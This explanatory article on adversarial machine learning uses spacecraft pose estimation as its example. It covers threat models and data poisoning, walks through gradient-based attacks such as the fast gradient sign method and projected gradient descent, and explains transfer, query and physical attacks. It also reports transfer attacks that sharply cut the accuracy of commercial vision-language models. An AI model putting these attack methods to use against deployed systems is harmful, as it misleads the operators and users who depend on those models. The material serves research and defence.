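# Why machine-learning systems can be exploited, and why their weaknesses are hard to remove

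## What a trained model is and how it can be attacked

Adversarial machine learning is the study of attacks on systems that learn from data, and of defences against those attacks. A machine-learning model is a mathematical function whose internal numbers are set by fitting it to examples. Neural networks, the usual models for images and language, can contain hundreds of millions of these numbers or more. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), a taxonomy from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), describes the attacks as exploiting the statistical nature of machine-learning systems. Unlike an ordinary hacker, the attacker may never break into a computer or find a bug, because the software can give a wrong answer while running as its makers intended.

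Researchers demonstrated such attacks on learned spam filters in 2004, and in 2013 two groups independently found an effective method that also worked on neural networks. NIST counted more than 11,000 papers published on the subject between 2021 and July 2024.

Breda, Markova and colleagues (2022) gave an early statement of the problem for space systems in the abstract of *Cyber Vulnerabilities and Risks of AI Technologies in Space Applications*, presented at the International Astronautical Congress in Paris. They wrote that AI algorithms "are not exempt from fundamental flaws" and that attackers can target them. They did not attack any models themselves, but examined which parts of a space mission each known weakness of AI systems could affect. They considered a model vulnerable if it performs its task well but malfunctions under particular conditions, whether those conditions arise by accident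 or an adversary creates them. They also pointed out that repairing a spacecraft after its mission has begun is often extremely difficult or impossible.

### Learned models on spacecraft

The European Space Agency launched the Φsat-2 satellite on 16 August 2024 (Albani, Melega and Longepe, 2026, *The ESA Φsat-2 mission*). It carries an application that discards images in which cloud hides the ground (ESA, *AI for cloud detection*). If the application discards a clear image by mistake, that picture is lost.

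More recently, learned controllers have been used in flight for attitude control, which means pointing the whole vehicle, and a mistake there could end the mission. The University of Würzburg (2025) tested one on its small satellite InnoCube during a nine-minute pass on 30 October 2025. The engineers had trained it entirely in simulation, according to *LeLaR* (2025), the paper on the flight. In July 2026 the US Air Force Research Laboratory, AFRL (2026), announced that a neural network had controlled the orientation of another small satellite without human intervention. The laboratory also flew watchdog and guardrail programs designed to take over if the network failed, but they ran only in "shadow mode", logging what they would have done.

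The evidence is thinner for most other uses. MoonNet, a neural network, travelled to the Moon in 2023 on the first mission of the Japanese company ispace, but *Development and Test of Deep Learning Techniques for Stereo based Pose Estimation* (2025) lists it as a technology demonstration payload, so its flight is weak evidence that neural networks are used to guide landings. *Risk Assessment for ML-Based Applications in Satellite Systems*, a survey by Shigol, Peled and colleagues for a workshop in February 2026, found that models that monitor telemetry (the temperatures, voltages and other readings a satellite sends home) are used to advise human operators, and that their published accuracy figures are often too high. Learned anti-jamming, in which a model picks radio frequencies to avoid interference, existed only in simulations and ground tests.

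Navigation relative to another spacecraft lies in between. In September 2019 NASA flew Seeker, an inspection craft about the size of a loaf of bread, beside the Cygnus cargo ship. *Seeker 1.0 GNC Flight Performance* (Pedrotty, Sullivan and colleagues, 2020) reports that its neural network "worked well" at finding Cygnus in camera images. The network supplied only a bearing. According to the Texas Spacecraft Laboratory's *Seeker* page, NASA was already funding research before the flight on a second version that would compute a full pose (position and orientation together), and that funding ran until September 2019. In 2025 the company Starfish Space used a single camera to guide one spacecraft to within about 1,250 metres of another. *Starfish Space announce Autonomous Rendezvous and Proximity mission success with Impulse Space* (Bergin, 2025) calls the software computer vision and does not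 specify whether it includes a neural network. In July 2026, *Addressing Domain Gap in Vision-Based RPO Technologies for Inspection and Life Extension* (Khan, 2026) still described a learned pose estimator as preparation for a coming demonstration in orbit.

### Written rules and fitted parameters

Seeker carried both kinds of software. Its flight manager was a state machine, a list of modes with conditions for switching between them, and needed only three commands from the ground. Its guidance program enforced a speed limit and a keep-out zone around Cygnus. People wrote those rules, and an engineer can point to the line of code that forbids the vehicle to come too close. No such line exists for finding Cygnus in a photograph, because nobody knows how to describe a cargo spacecraft against cloud, ocean and black sky in terms of pixel brightness. The engineers used a network fitted to examples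 instead.

Hand-written software also fails. Pedrotty and colleagues found that Seeker's navigation program had wrongly used the camera's bearing in its estimate of distance along the track, but a programmer can find that mistake in the code and correct it. An error in a neural network, by contrast, is spread across many numbers, none of which is wrong on its own. Shigol and colleagues cite this opacity as one reason learned models are harder to validate than conventional flight software.

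The numbers inside a model are its *parameters*, written as $\theta$. The *input* $x$ is also a list of numbers, such as the brightness of every pixel in an image. A neural network turns the input into an output through a series of *layers*. Each layer computes weighted sums of the numbers it receives, using parameters as the weights, and adds another parameter to each sum. Many networks then apply a *ReLU* (rectified linear unit), the function $\max(0, z)$, which keeps positive numbers and replaces negative ones with zero. Without ReLU or another nonlinear function between them, the layers would be equivalent to a single layer of weighted sums.

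A very small network shows the parts at work. Let the input be the brightness of two neighbouring pixels, $a$ and $b$, each between 0 and 255, and let the task be to report whether an edge runs between them:

$$h_1 = \max(0,\, a-b), \qquad h_2 = \max(0,\, b-a), \qquad s = h_1 + h_2 - 20.$$

The answer is "edge" when the score $s$ is above zero, which happens when the two pixels differ by more than 20. This network has nine parameters: four multipliers and two added constants (both zero) in its first layer, then two multipliers and the constant −20 in its second. On a chart of $a$ against $b$, the answer changes along two parallel lines where the pixels differ by exactly 20, called the *decision boundary*. With $a = 100$ and $b = 70$, the score is 10. Raising $a$ by one raises the score by one, and raising $b$ by one lowers it by one, so the list of slopes, or *gradient*, with respect to the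 input is $(1, -1)$. The score also has a gradient with respect to the nine parameters, and training depends on gradients of this kind.

### Training a pose estimator

*Bridging the Domain Gap for Flight-Ready Spaceborne Vision* (Park and D'Amico, 2024) describes the typical satellite in need of inspection, refuelling or removal as having no radio link to the approaching spacecraft and no markers on its surface. The approaching spacecraft therefore has to work out the satellite's pose (its position and orientation) with its own sensors. A camera is attractive because it is light and uses little power, whereas the laser ranging unit on one commercial docking mission weighed at least 12 kilograms and drew about 71 watts.

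Church and Nikolian (2026), in *Vision Foundation Models with Synthetic-Only Training for Monocular Spacecraft Pose Estimation*, built one of the most accurate systems of this kind. A neural network turns a 448-by-448-pixel crop of the camera image into eleven heatmaps, each with a peak where one of eleven chosen points on the satellite should appear. A hand-written geometric solver then finds the satellite position and orientation that would put the known three-dimensional points at those places in the image. The core of the network is DINOv3, an image model from Meta whose best-performing version here has 840 million parameters. Church and Nikolian kept the original parameters fixed and trained a small set of added ones, along with the part that produces the heatmaps.

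Their training set held about 48,000 computer-generated pictures of a satellite called Tango. For each picture $x_i$ the correct heatmaps $y_i$ are available, because the rendering software put the satellite where it is. The *loss* $\ell$ measures how wrong an output is: here, the squared difference between the network's heatmaps and the correct ones. Training looks for parameters that make the average loss over the whole sample small:

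$$\min_\theta \; \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \ell\big(f_\theta(x_i),\, y_i\big),$$

where $f_\theta(x_i)$ is the network's output for picture $i$ and $n$ is the number of pictures. The procedure takes 32 pictures at a time, computes the gradient of their average loss with respect to the trainable parameters, and shifts each parameter a little in the direction that lowers the loss. Thirty passes through the pictures come to roughly 45,000 such shifts.

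Church and Nikolian then tested the result on 9,531 photographs of a physical mock-up of Tango in a Stanford laboratory. Their best configuration, which combines three separately trained networks, had an average orientation error of 1.17° under soft light imitating the Earth's glow and 1.56° under a lamp imitating direct sun. They cropped the photographs using the true pose, so these figures exclude any error from locating the satellite in the full frame. One network also ran on a small computer board from a family that has flown, taking 134 milliseconds per pass at its fastest, but the board has not yet been radiation-tested with this software.

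### What a low average leaves open

Thirteen of the 9,531 photographs defeated the system. Many of the failures were errors of more than 30°, often because the network had placed the points as if in a mirror, Tango being nearly symmetrical. The average hardly registers such events. For a single-network version, leaving out every frame with an error above 30° would have lowered the mean only from 1.34° to 1.23° in soft light, and from 1.84° to 1.52° in harsh light. A designer who cares about typical performance can reasonably accept that. An attacker has a different problem to solve:

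$$\max_{\|\delta\| \le \varepsilon} \; \ell\big(f_\theta(x+\delta),\, y\big).$$

Here $\delta$ is a change to one input, and $\varepsilon$, the *perturbation budget*, is the largest change the attacker may make under some measure of distance, such as the biggest change to any one pixel. Training reduces the average loss over many inputs, so it can leave failures that are too rare to affect that average much. The attacker searches near a single input for the worst result, and one such failure is enough.

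Some of the rare failures can be detected from the network's low confidence. The heatmap peaks were much weaker on the badly wrong frames, and Church and Nikolian calculate that withholding the least confident 2% of answers from the single-network version would have removed every error above 30°. This protects against chance failures but is less relevant to attacks, because the laboratory tests varied the lighting and the satellite's pose and did not search for images on which the network is both confident and wrong.

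A good average on the training pictures also predicts good performance later only if the later pictures resemble them, and pictures taken in orbit may not. Close approaches between satellites are rare, so engineers train on rendered images. According to *CAD-Free Learning of Spacecraft Pose Estimators via NeRF-Based Augmentations* (2026), these fail to reproduce the range of lighting, the glint of metal, and the way shadows move. Laboratory photographs of a mock-up are closer to pictures from orbit but still differ from them, because an inexpensive mock-up has different surface materials from the real satellite, as Park and D'Amico observe.

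Nobody has specified the correct output for most of the images a model could receive, either. The number of possible 448-by-448-pixel crops with 256 shades of grey has more than 480,000 digits, and the training set gives the correct output for about 48,000 of them. Often nobody could specify it. Some of the thirteen failures came from frames that were almost black or washed out by glare, and it is not obvious what pose a perfect program should report when no satellite is visible. Seeker's keep-out rule, by contrast, specified for every position in space whether the vehicle was allowed there. Cryptographers can prove some of their algorithms secure because they can state exactly what security means and under what conditions. NIST notes that widely used machine-learning algorithms have no comparable proofs, and that engineers mostly adopt defences because they seem to work.

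### Threat models

Whether a model is secure depends on who is attacking it. A *threat model* is a description of what the attacker wants, knows and can change. Without one, a claim of robustness is hard to test.

NIST classifies attackers' goals by the kind of damage they cause. An attack on integrity makes the model produce wrong outputs, such as a false estimate of a spacecraft's position and orientation. An attack on availability prevents the model from producing outputs in time, which matters when two spacecraft are approaching each other. An attack on privacy extracts the training data or the model itself.

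In a *white-box* attack, the attacker knows the model's internal parameters and, under NIST's definition, its design and training data too. Few real attackers know this much, but researchers assume it because a defence that survives a fully informed opponent should survive a less informed one. A *black-box* attacker does not know the parameters and may only be able to submit inputs and read the answers. Keeping a model secret is weak protection. According to NIST, recent black-box attacks on classifiers typically need fewer than 1,000 queries, and an attacker who cannot query the model at all can build a substitute, attack that, and hope the same attack works on the original. A satellite is hard to query, but Church and Nikolian started from an existing image model and a published set of pictures, and an opponent with the same materials could make a fair imitation of their system.

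An attacker's access to a system is separate from their knowledge of it. The owner of a satellite can change every photograph a visiting spacecraft takes of it by repainting it, without knowing anything about the network on board the spacecraft. A contractor who renders training pictures can influence every parameter in a model without ever having access to the finished version.

These two cases represent the two main types of attack. The repainted satellite is an attack on inputs. The attacker leaves the parameters $\theta$ unchanged and alters $x$ to produce an *adversarial example*, an input changed on purpose, usually slightly, so that the model gives a wrong output. The contractor attacks training by *poisoning*, which means corrupting the examples so that fitting the model to them produces bad parameters. Breda and colleagues also use "data poisoning" for manipulated inputs after deployment,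 but NIST limits the term to training. The distinction affects what a defender can do. The defender can inspect training data for poisoning before the model goes into service. An adversarial example arrives when the model is already in use, possibly in orbit, and the attacker can choose it after studying the finished model.

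## How a small change to an input flips the output

The two groups that found an effective attack in 2013 both used the target model's gradient. *Evasion attacks against machine learning at test time* (Biggio, Corona and colleagues, 2017, first presented in 2013) describes an attack on programs that detect malware in PDF files. The detectors counted how often each of about 100 keywords appeared in a file. Deleting content can corrupt a PDF, so the attackers only added keywords, which they chose using the gradient of the detector's score. A linear detector, which multiplies each count by a weight and adds up the results, almost always classified the malicious file as harmless after five to ten additions.

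In December of that year, *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues, 2013) reported the same weakness in deep networks that classify images. The researchers searched for the smallest change to a picture that would produce a chosen wrong label, and on photographs the changes were too faint for a person to see. Random noise did much less damage. Even when it made handwritten digits hardly readable, the network still labelled about half of them correctly. Networks with a different design or different training examples also mislabelled many of the altered pictures.

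### The attack problem

Write $F(x)$ for the class that a model assigns to an input $x$. The attacker looks for a change $\delta$ such that

$$F(x+\delta) \neq F(x), \qquad \|\delta\| \le \varepsilon,$$

with every value of $x+\delta$ still in the range that an image can hold. This is an *untargeted* attack, in which any wrong answer will do. In a *targeted* attack the attacker wants one particular wrong class $t$, so the condition becomes $F(x+\delta) = t$. A pose estimator has no classes, but an attacker can ask instead for an orientation error above some number of degrees, and the rest of the problem stays the same.

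Szegedy and colleagues fixed the target class and looked for the smallest $\delta$ that reached it. That problem can be very difficult to solve directly, according to Carlini and Wagner (2016), in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, so Szegedy and colleagues minimised a sum instead:

$$c\,\|\delta\|_2^2 + \ell_t(x+\delta).$$

The loss $\ell_t$ is small when the model answers $t$, and the constant $c$ sets how much the size of the change counts relative to the loss. The attack was run with different values of $c$ to find the one that gave the smallest successful change.

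The size $\|\delta\|$ can mean several things. Most work on images uses one of two distances:

$$\|\delta\|_\infty = \max_i |\delta_i|, \qquad \|\delta\|_2 = \sqrt{\textstyle\sum_i \delta_i^2}.$$

The $L_\infty$ distance is the largest change to any single value, and the $L_2$ distance is the ordinary straight-line distance between the two images. A colour image of 32 by 32 pixels has 3,072 values, three for each pixel. On a scale from 0 (black) to 1 (full brightness), an $L_\infty$ budget of 8/255 lets the attacker change every value by up to 8 of the 255 brightness steps in an ordinary digital image. Changing them all by the full 8 steps gives an $L_2$ distance of about 1.74. The attacker could stay within that $L_2$ distance by changing only three values from 0 to 1. An $L_\infty$ limit therefore keeps the change faint everywhere, while an $L_2$ limit also permits a few strong changes.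 Carlini and Wagner also used a third distance, $L_0$, which counts how many values differ.

None of these distances measures what people notice. Shifting a picture sideways by one pixel can greatly change many pixel values, even though the picture looks the same. In *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017) used $L_\infty$ and said that finding better measures of visual similarity was important future work. For PDF files, Biggio and colleagues counted the added keywords.

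### Many small changes add up

A linear model shows how such faint changes can matter. Let it compute a score from 3,072 pixel values,

$$s = \sum_{i=1}^{3072} w_i x_i + b,$$

and answer "satellite" when the score is above zero. Suppose that every weight $w_i$ is either +0.01 or −0.01. To lower the score, the attacker darkens each value that has a positive weight and brightens each value that has a negative one, always by 8/255. A single value contributes only about 0.0003, but all the contributions have the same sign, so the total change is

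$$3072 \times 0.01 \times \tfrac{8}{255} \approx 0.96.$$

An image that scored 0.5 now scores −0.46, and the satellite has disappeared as far as the output is concerned.

Now suppose that a coin toss decides whether each value goes up or down by 8/255. Most of the contributions cancel. A sum of $n$ independent terms of equal size and random sign typically grows with $\sqrt{n}$ and not with $n$, so the score typically moves by

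$$\sqrt{3072} \times 0.01 \times \tfrac{8}{255} \approx 0.017.$$

The two changes have the same size in both $L_\infty$ and $L_2$ and differ only in direction, but the aligned one moves the score about 55 times as far (the square root of 3,072).

Image networks often take pictures of 224 by 224 pixels, which have 150,528 values. With the same weights and budget the figures become:

| Values in the image | Change aligned with the weights | Typical random change | Ratio |
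|---|---|---|---|
| 3,072 | 0.96 | 0.017 | 55 |
| 150,528 | 47.2 | 0.12 | 388 |

The growth from 0.96 to 47.2 exaggerates the effect, because models with more inputs usually have smaller weights. The larger picture has 49 times as many values. If the model's weights are seven times smaller, random noise moves the score by about 0.017, the same as for the smaller picture, but the aligned change still moves it by 6.7.

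Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) gave the general form of this argument in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*: with $n$ inputs and weights of average size $m$, an aligned change of $\varepsilon$ to each input moves the score by $\varepsilon m n$. They tried it on a linear model that tells handwritten 3s from 7s. The model misread 1.6% of the ordinary digits and 99% of those altered with $\varepsilon = 0.25$. That is a large change, but the digits are almost purely black and white, and people can still read the altered ones easily.

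### Attacks that follow the gradient

A deep network is not linear, and researchers disagree about how much of its weakness the linear argument explains. An attacker can use the argument anyway, because the gradient gives a linear approximation of the loss near any one input:

$$\ell(x+\delta) \approx \ell(x) + g \cdot \delta, \qquad g = \nabla_x\, \ell\big(f_\theta(x), y\big).$$

The slopes in $g$ now play the part of the weights. The attacker runs the network on the picture, compares the output with the correct answer $y$, and computes how the loss would change with each pixel value. This takes about as much work as one training step, except that the parameters stay fixed. Under an $L_\infty$ budget, the largest increase in the approximate loss comes from moving every value by the full $\varepsilon$ in the direction of its slope:

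$$x' = x + \varepsilon\,\operatorname{sign}(g).$$

Goodfellow and colleagues named this the *fast gradient sign method*. At $\varepsilon = 0.25$ it made one of their neural networks misclassify 89.4% of a standard set of handwritten digits, with an average confidence of 97.6% in the wrong answers. If the $L_2$ norm of the change is limited to $\varepsilon$ instead, the best single step is $\varepsilon g / \|g\|_2$, which changes values with steeper slopes more.

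A single large step can also fail where a smaller one works. The two-pixel edge detector from the previous section reports an edge while its score, $|a-b| - 20$, is positive. At $a = 100$ and $b = 70$, the score is 10. To hide the edge, an attacker darkens $a$ and brightens $b$. Changing each pixel by 6 brightness levels gives 94 and 76, which lowers the score to −2, and the detector no longer reports an edge. Changing each by 30 gives 70 and 100, which swaps the two values and returns the score to 10, so the detector still reports an edge. The large step fails because it follows the slopes at the starting point, which reverse once $b$ is brighter than $a$.

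*Projected gradient descent* avoids this by taking many small steps and computing the slopes again after each one. (For an attacker who raises the loss it is really an ascent, but the name has stuck.) In the form that Mądry and colleagues used, with a step size $\alpha$ smaller than the budget, it works as follows:

1. Start from the original picture $x$, or from a random point within the budget around it.
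2. Compute the gradient of the loss at the current picture $x^t$.
3. Move every value by $\alpha$ in the direction of its slope.
4. Return any value that has moved more than $\varepsilon$ from the original to the limit, and any value outside the valid range to the nearest valid one. This is the projection, written $\Pi$.
5. Repeat from the second step for a fixed number of rounds.

In a formula,

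$$x^{t+1} = \Pi\Big(x^t + \alpha\,\operatorname{sign}\big(\nabla_x\, \ell(f_\theta(x^t), y)\big)\Big).$$

For small colour photographs, Mądry and colleagues set the budget to 8 brightness steps and $\alpha$ to 2, and their strongest attack took 20 rounds. A pixel value that starts at 100 and keeps a positive slope goes to 102, 104, 106 and 108, where the projection holds it. If its slope later turns negative because the rest of the picture has changed, the value goes back down. On the edge detector, three rounds with steps of this size bring the two pixels to 94 and 76. Further rounds make them nearly equal and keep them that way, so the attack now succeeds even with the budget of 30.

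Within the allowed changes to an input, a deep network's loss has many separate peaks, and projected gradient descent climbs only one of them per run. To test how much this matters, Mądry and colleagues ran it from 100,000 random starting points around each of several pictures. The peaks it found were far apart but nearly equal in height. The team concluded that an attacker who relies on gradients is unlikely to do much better, though they could not rule out a rare, much higher peak that no run had found.

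A few steps are usually more than enough to flip an ordinary network's output. In *Geometry Is Not Robustness*, Durgule (2026) trained a small network to recognise ten kinds of clothing in grey 28-by-28-pixel images. It classified 91.6% of 10,000 test images correctly. Under a 20-step attack with $\varepsilon = 0.1$ and three random starts, it classified none of them correctly. When Durgule recorded the attack step by step, most images were already misclassified after the first step.

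The search can also stall where the slopes are close to zero, which can make a detector look more robust than it is. Biggio and colleagues found their neural-network malware detectors much harder to evade than the linear ones, because for most malicious files the search stopped after a few steps. When they added a term that pulled each file towards known harmless files, the search had a direction to follow and evasion became much more successful.

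### Attacks without the parameters

Both gradient methods need the model's parameters, which many attackers do not have. In a *transfer attack*, the attacker develops the attack on a substitute model and then uses it on the real target. Biggio and colleagues trained substitutes on only 100 PDF files, labelled by the target detector. Their attacks succeeded only slightly less often than attacks with full knowledge of the target.

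The linear example shows why a rough substitute can be good enough. Suppose the substitute's weights agree in sign with the target's on only 60% of the 3,072 values. The attacker pushes 60% of the values in the right direction and 40% in the wrong one. The net effect is 20% of the full 0.96, or about 0.19, which is still eleven times the effect of random noise.

Separately trained models agree much more than chance would suggest, because they learn the same task from similar data. Goodfellow and colleagues argued that networks trained by the usual methods all resemble the linear model that the same data would produce, and that this linear model changes little from one training set to another. They also found that altered pictures that fool a model fill broad, continuous regions. A change made to fool one model can therefore fool a second if it points roughly along the second model's gradient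 and is large enough.

To test the idea, Goodfellow and colleagues used a deep network to create altered digits and showed them to two simpler models. When the deep network and a linear model were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 84.6% of the time. The figure was 54.3% for a model that responds only to inputs close to stored examples, and so is much less linear. The difference supports the explanation, although even the less linear model agreed with the deep network far more often than it would have by guessing randomly among the wrong digits. The researchers said that their account did not cover every shared error.

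An attacker who can submit inputs to the target does not need a substitute. Nie, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *One Attack to Fool Them All*, distinguish query attacks that use the model's confidence scores from those that use only its final answer. With scores, the attacker can measure a slope directly by raising one pixel value a little, lowering it a little, and comparing the results:

$$g_i \approx \frac{s(x + h e_i) - s(x - h e_i)}{2h},$$

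where $e_i$ is a change to value $i$ alone and $h$ is a small number. Done one value at a time, this takes 6,144 queries for the small image and 301,056 for the larger one. Practical attacks save most of them by changing many values at once in random patterns, or by trying random changes and keeping those that lower the score of the correct class. The low query counts that NIST reports depend on savings of this kind.

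If the model returns only a label, the attacker can begin with a very different picture that already gets the wrong answer. The attacker moves it towards the original in small steps, using a query at each step to check that the answer is still wrong. The search ends with a picture just across the decision boundary that looks much like the original. Query attacks adapt to the actual target, but its operator may notice the many similar pictures they send. A transfer attack can succeed with a single submission.

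### Changes that must survive the physical world

All these methods set pixel values directly, which the owner who repaints a satellite to mislead a visiting spacecraft cannot do. Paint and printer ink reproduce only some colours. Distance merges many points on the surface into one pixel, a new angle stretches some parts of the pattern and hides others, and lighting changes the brightness of the whole pattern. A change designed for one exact image relies on thousands of small contributions, each with the right sign at the right pixel. If the camera moves slightly, many of them land on the wrong pixels and begin to cancel out, as random noise does.

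Attackers deal with this by including the variation in the search. Let $\mathcal{T}$ be a range of conditions, and let $t$ stand for one combination of distance, angle, lighting and colour error drawn from it. The attacker looks for the change that works best on average:

$$\max_{\delta}\; \mathbb{E}_{t \sim \mathcal{T}}\Big[\ell\big(f_\theta(t(x+\delta)),\, y\big)\Big].$$

At each step the attacker simulates the object under several randomly chosen conditions, computes the gradient for each, and follows their average. Details that help the attack from only one viewpoint average out, and the features that remain are usually larger and easier to see. Many physical attackers don't try to keep the change faint and instead limit the area they change, as with a sticker or a printed patch.

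In 2017 Anish Athalye and colleagues at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology used this averaging method to design the surface colours of a toy turtle, then 3D-printed it. They photographed it 100 times from a wide range of viewpoints. A widely used image classifier labelled it a rifle, the target they had chosen, in 82 of the photographs and a turtle in only 2. The experiment showed that one pattern can work from many angles. Because the researchers knew the classifier's parameters, it did not test whether an outsider could find such a pattern.

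Researchers have since tried physical attacks on models that drive vehicles. An attack tested by Zhang and colleagues changed the vehicle's path in 70% of physical trials, according to *Breaking the weakest link to evade vision language models* (Zini, Addad and Kapusta, 2026).

### Vision-language models in 2025 and 2026

A *vision-language model* takes a picture and a written question and answers in text. Its *vision encoder* turns the picture into lists of numbers, which a language model processes together with the question. Both parts are neural networks, so an attacker who has the parameters can compute a gradient through both, back to the pixels.

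Fox, Buchanan and Papadopoulos (2025), in *Adversarial Robustness of Vision in Open Foundation Models*, used projected gradient descent to attack two openly available models on 500 questions about photographs. At a budget of 8/255, the accuracy of LLaVA-1.5-13B fell from 87.4% to 79.0%, and that of Llama 3.2 Vision from 42.8% to 33.0%. These modest losses are weak evidence of robustness, because the attack was probably far from the strongest possible. At a budget of 255/255, an attacker may replace the photograph with any picture, yet LLaVA still answered 51.4% of the questions correctly. Lenient scoring and questions that a model can guess without seeing the photograph may explain part of this. Llama also scored three points higher at 16/255 than at 8/255. That difference could be chance in a sample of this size, but the larger budget should have helped the attacker, since it permits every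 change that the smaller one does. Llama's accuracy before the attack was far below the 75.2% that Meta reports, and Fox and colleagues attribute the gap mainly to details of their own set-up.

Zini and colleagues obtained much larger effects by attacking the vision encoder alone. It holds between 1.6% and 18% of the parameters in the four open models they tested, so computing the gradient takes little computation. Over 50 steps, they altered each picture to move the encoder's output as far as possible from its output for the original. At $\varepsilon = 0.05$, or about 13 brightness levels, between 93.0% and 99.8% of the altered pictures led the models to describe something other than the original scene. Making a model describe a particular unrelated picture was much harder, and succeeded for 41% of the pictures with Granite-Vision, 26% with FastVLM, 9% with Qwen2.5-VL and 2% with Phi-3.5-Vision.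 A small language model judged whether two descriptions matched, so these rates depend on its judgement and do not translate directly into accuracy on questions.

The developers of the leading commercial models keep the parameters secret, so Nie and colleagues used transfer, with three public versions of CLIP as substitutes. CLIP gives similar lists of numbers to a picture and to a caption that fits it. For each original picture, they chose an unrelated target picture, then altered the original until CLIP's numbers for it resembled those for the target and its captions. To avoid a change that relied on the quirks of one substitute, they averaged over the three models, over ten random crops of the picture, and over versions of each network with parts randomly switched off. They also penalised changes that worked much better in some of these conditions than in others. The averaging serves the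 same purpose as it did for the turtle, but over models instead of viewpoints. Each picture took about four minutes on one graphics card, and the search did not query the commercial models.

Nie and colleagues then asked six commercial models questions about the original pictures. These are the accuracies before and after the attack, at a budget of 16/255:

| Model | Original pictures | Altered pictures |
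|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 69.6% | 21.9% |
| Claude 4.6 | 45.2% | 7.4% |
| Gemini 3.1 | 67.6% | 22.3% |
| Grok 4.1 | 45.2% | 14.1% |
| Qwen 3.5 | 78.8% | 20.5% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 57.5% | 10.3% |
| Average | 60.7% | 16.1% |

Nie and colleagues cite the documentation of Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite for their Claude and Gemini entries, and neither is the largest model in its family. The budget of 16/255 is also twice the 8/255 common in tests on small photographs. In a separate test on almost the same models, they counted how often a model shown the altered picture described the target picture. This happened 47.7% of the time at 8/255, 67.3% at 12/255 and 81.4% at 16/255.

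An older method, M-Attack, reached only 39.7% with the same three substitutes and the largest of these budgets. Both tests used the same models, so their apparent resistance to M-Attack came from a weakness in the attack. A better attack may likewise exceed the 81.4%.

More reasoning did not reliably protect the models either. Nie and colleagues repeated the attack on two newer models, GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8, at five levels of reasoning effort. The attack succeeded on GPT-5.5 64% of the time when the model answered at once and 70% of the time when it reasoned at high effort. A likely reason is that the language model reasons from the encoder's output, which the attack has already corrupted.

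## Explanations of why small changes work

An attacker can use gradients to work out how to alter a picture, but gradients do not explain why training produces networks that react so strongly to changes people can hardly see. Researchers have proposed several causes but have not agreed on one, which matters in practice because each cause calls for a different repair.

### Local linearity

Researchers first attributed the effect of small changes to the extreme nonlinearity of deep networks, or to overfitting, in which a model fits chance patterns in its training data. Goodfellow and colleagues argued instead that the networks are too linear. Engineers favour components such as ReLU because nearly linear networks are easier to train. In a nearly linear function of thousands of inputs, many small changes to the inputs add up to a large change in the output, as the calculation in the previous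 section showed.

If this explanation is right, a single step along the gradient should often fool a network, which it does, and strongly nonlinear models should resist attack better. Goodfellow and colleagues tested this by directly attacking a radial basis function network, the less linear of the two simple models in their transfer test. It misclassified 55.4% of the altered digits, but its average confidence in those wrong answers was only 1.2%, compared with 60.6% on ordinary digits. However, such networks generalise poorly, and every deeper nonlinear design the team tried that could resist the attack had a high error even on its training data.

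"Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples" tested the idea that small changes work because each network has its own quirks, which would cancel out in a group. The paper combined twelve separately trained networks, and an attack on the whole group still caused errors on 91.1% of the handwritten digits.

The linear explanation is incomplete. A ReLU network is exactly linear within each of many small regions of the input space, but its slopes can change at the borders between regions. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) reports that pictures and their altered versions lie in different regions, and that the path between them crosses more borders than a path in a random direction. The paper concludes that this falsifies the linear explanation, but the finding rules out only exact linearity. A network can still be nearly linear along a path that crosses many borders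 if its slopes change little at each one.

Linearity is harder to reconcile with the success of attacks that take many steps. *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment* (Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli, 2026) points out that these attacks work much better than single-step ones. If the loss were close to linear within the budget, recomputing the slopes after each step would gain the attacker very little.

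Linearity alone does not make a model fragile. Nakkiran (2019), in *Adversarial Examples are Just Bugs, Too*, describes a task in which every picture is all black or all white, apart from a little noise in each pixel. With black at −1 and white at +1, a linear model can classify each picture by averaging its 3,072 values. An attacker who darkens every value of a white picture by 0.5 lowers the average from about 1 to about 0.5, and the answer stays the same. The attacker's small changes add up, but so does the evidence for the right answer. The linear argument therefore explains how an attack succeeds against a model that relies on many weak clues, but not why training produces such models.

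### Predictive patterns that people do not notice

Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019) argued in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* that ordinary pictures contain faint patterns that help to predict the correct class, and that training rewards a network for using them.

In their definition, a *feature* is any function $f$ that turns an input into a number, scaled to have a mean of zero and a variance of one. With two classes, labelled $y = +1$ and $y = -1$, a feature is useful if it agrees with the label on average:

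$$\mathbb{E}\big[y\,f(x)\big] \ge \rho > 0.$$

It is robustly useful if it still agrees on average after an attacker has made the worst allowed change to each input:

$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\min_{\|\delta\|\le\varepsilon}\, y\,f(x+\delta)\Big] \ge \gamma > 0.$$

A *non-robust feature* is useful but does not meet this stricter condition. Suppose a feature is always +1 or −1 and matches the label on 90% of pictures. Its usefulness is 0.9 − 0.1 = 0.8. If a faint change to any picture can give the feature the wrong sign, its usefulness under attack is −1. Ordinary training takes only the 0.8 into account.

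To find out whether such features exist in real pictures, the team used CIFAR-10, a standard collection of 32-by-32-pixel colour photographs in ten classes. They first trained an ordinary network. For each training picture, they chose a class at random, altered the picture slightly until the network assigned it to that class, and relabelled it to match. A picture that still looked like a dog might now be labelled "cat". They then trained a new network on only these pictures and tested it on ordinary photographs with correct labels.

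In a harder version, a fixed rule set the new labels, so that all dogs, for example, moved to the same wrong class. Everything a person could see in the training pictures then pointed consistently to the wrong answer. The team repeated both versions on a restricted form of ImageNet, a collection of larger photographs. The table gives the accuracy on ordinary test pictures:

| Training pictures | CIFAR-10 | Restricted ImageNet |
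|---|---|---|
| Original, correct labels | 95.3% | 96.6% |
| Altered, random labels | 63.3% | 87.9% |
| Altered, labels shifted by a rule | 43.7% | 64.4% |

Ilyas and colleagues concluded that the small changes that fool image classifiers contain patterns that also occur in ordinary pictures and help to classify them.

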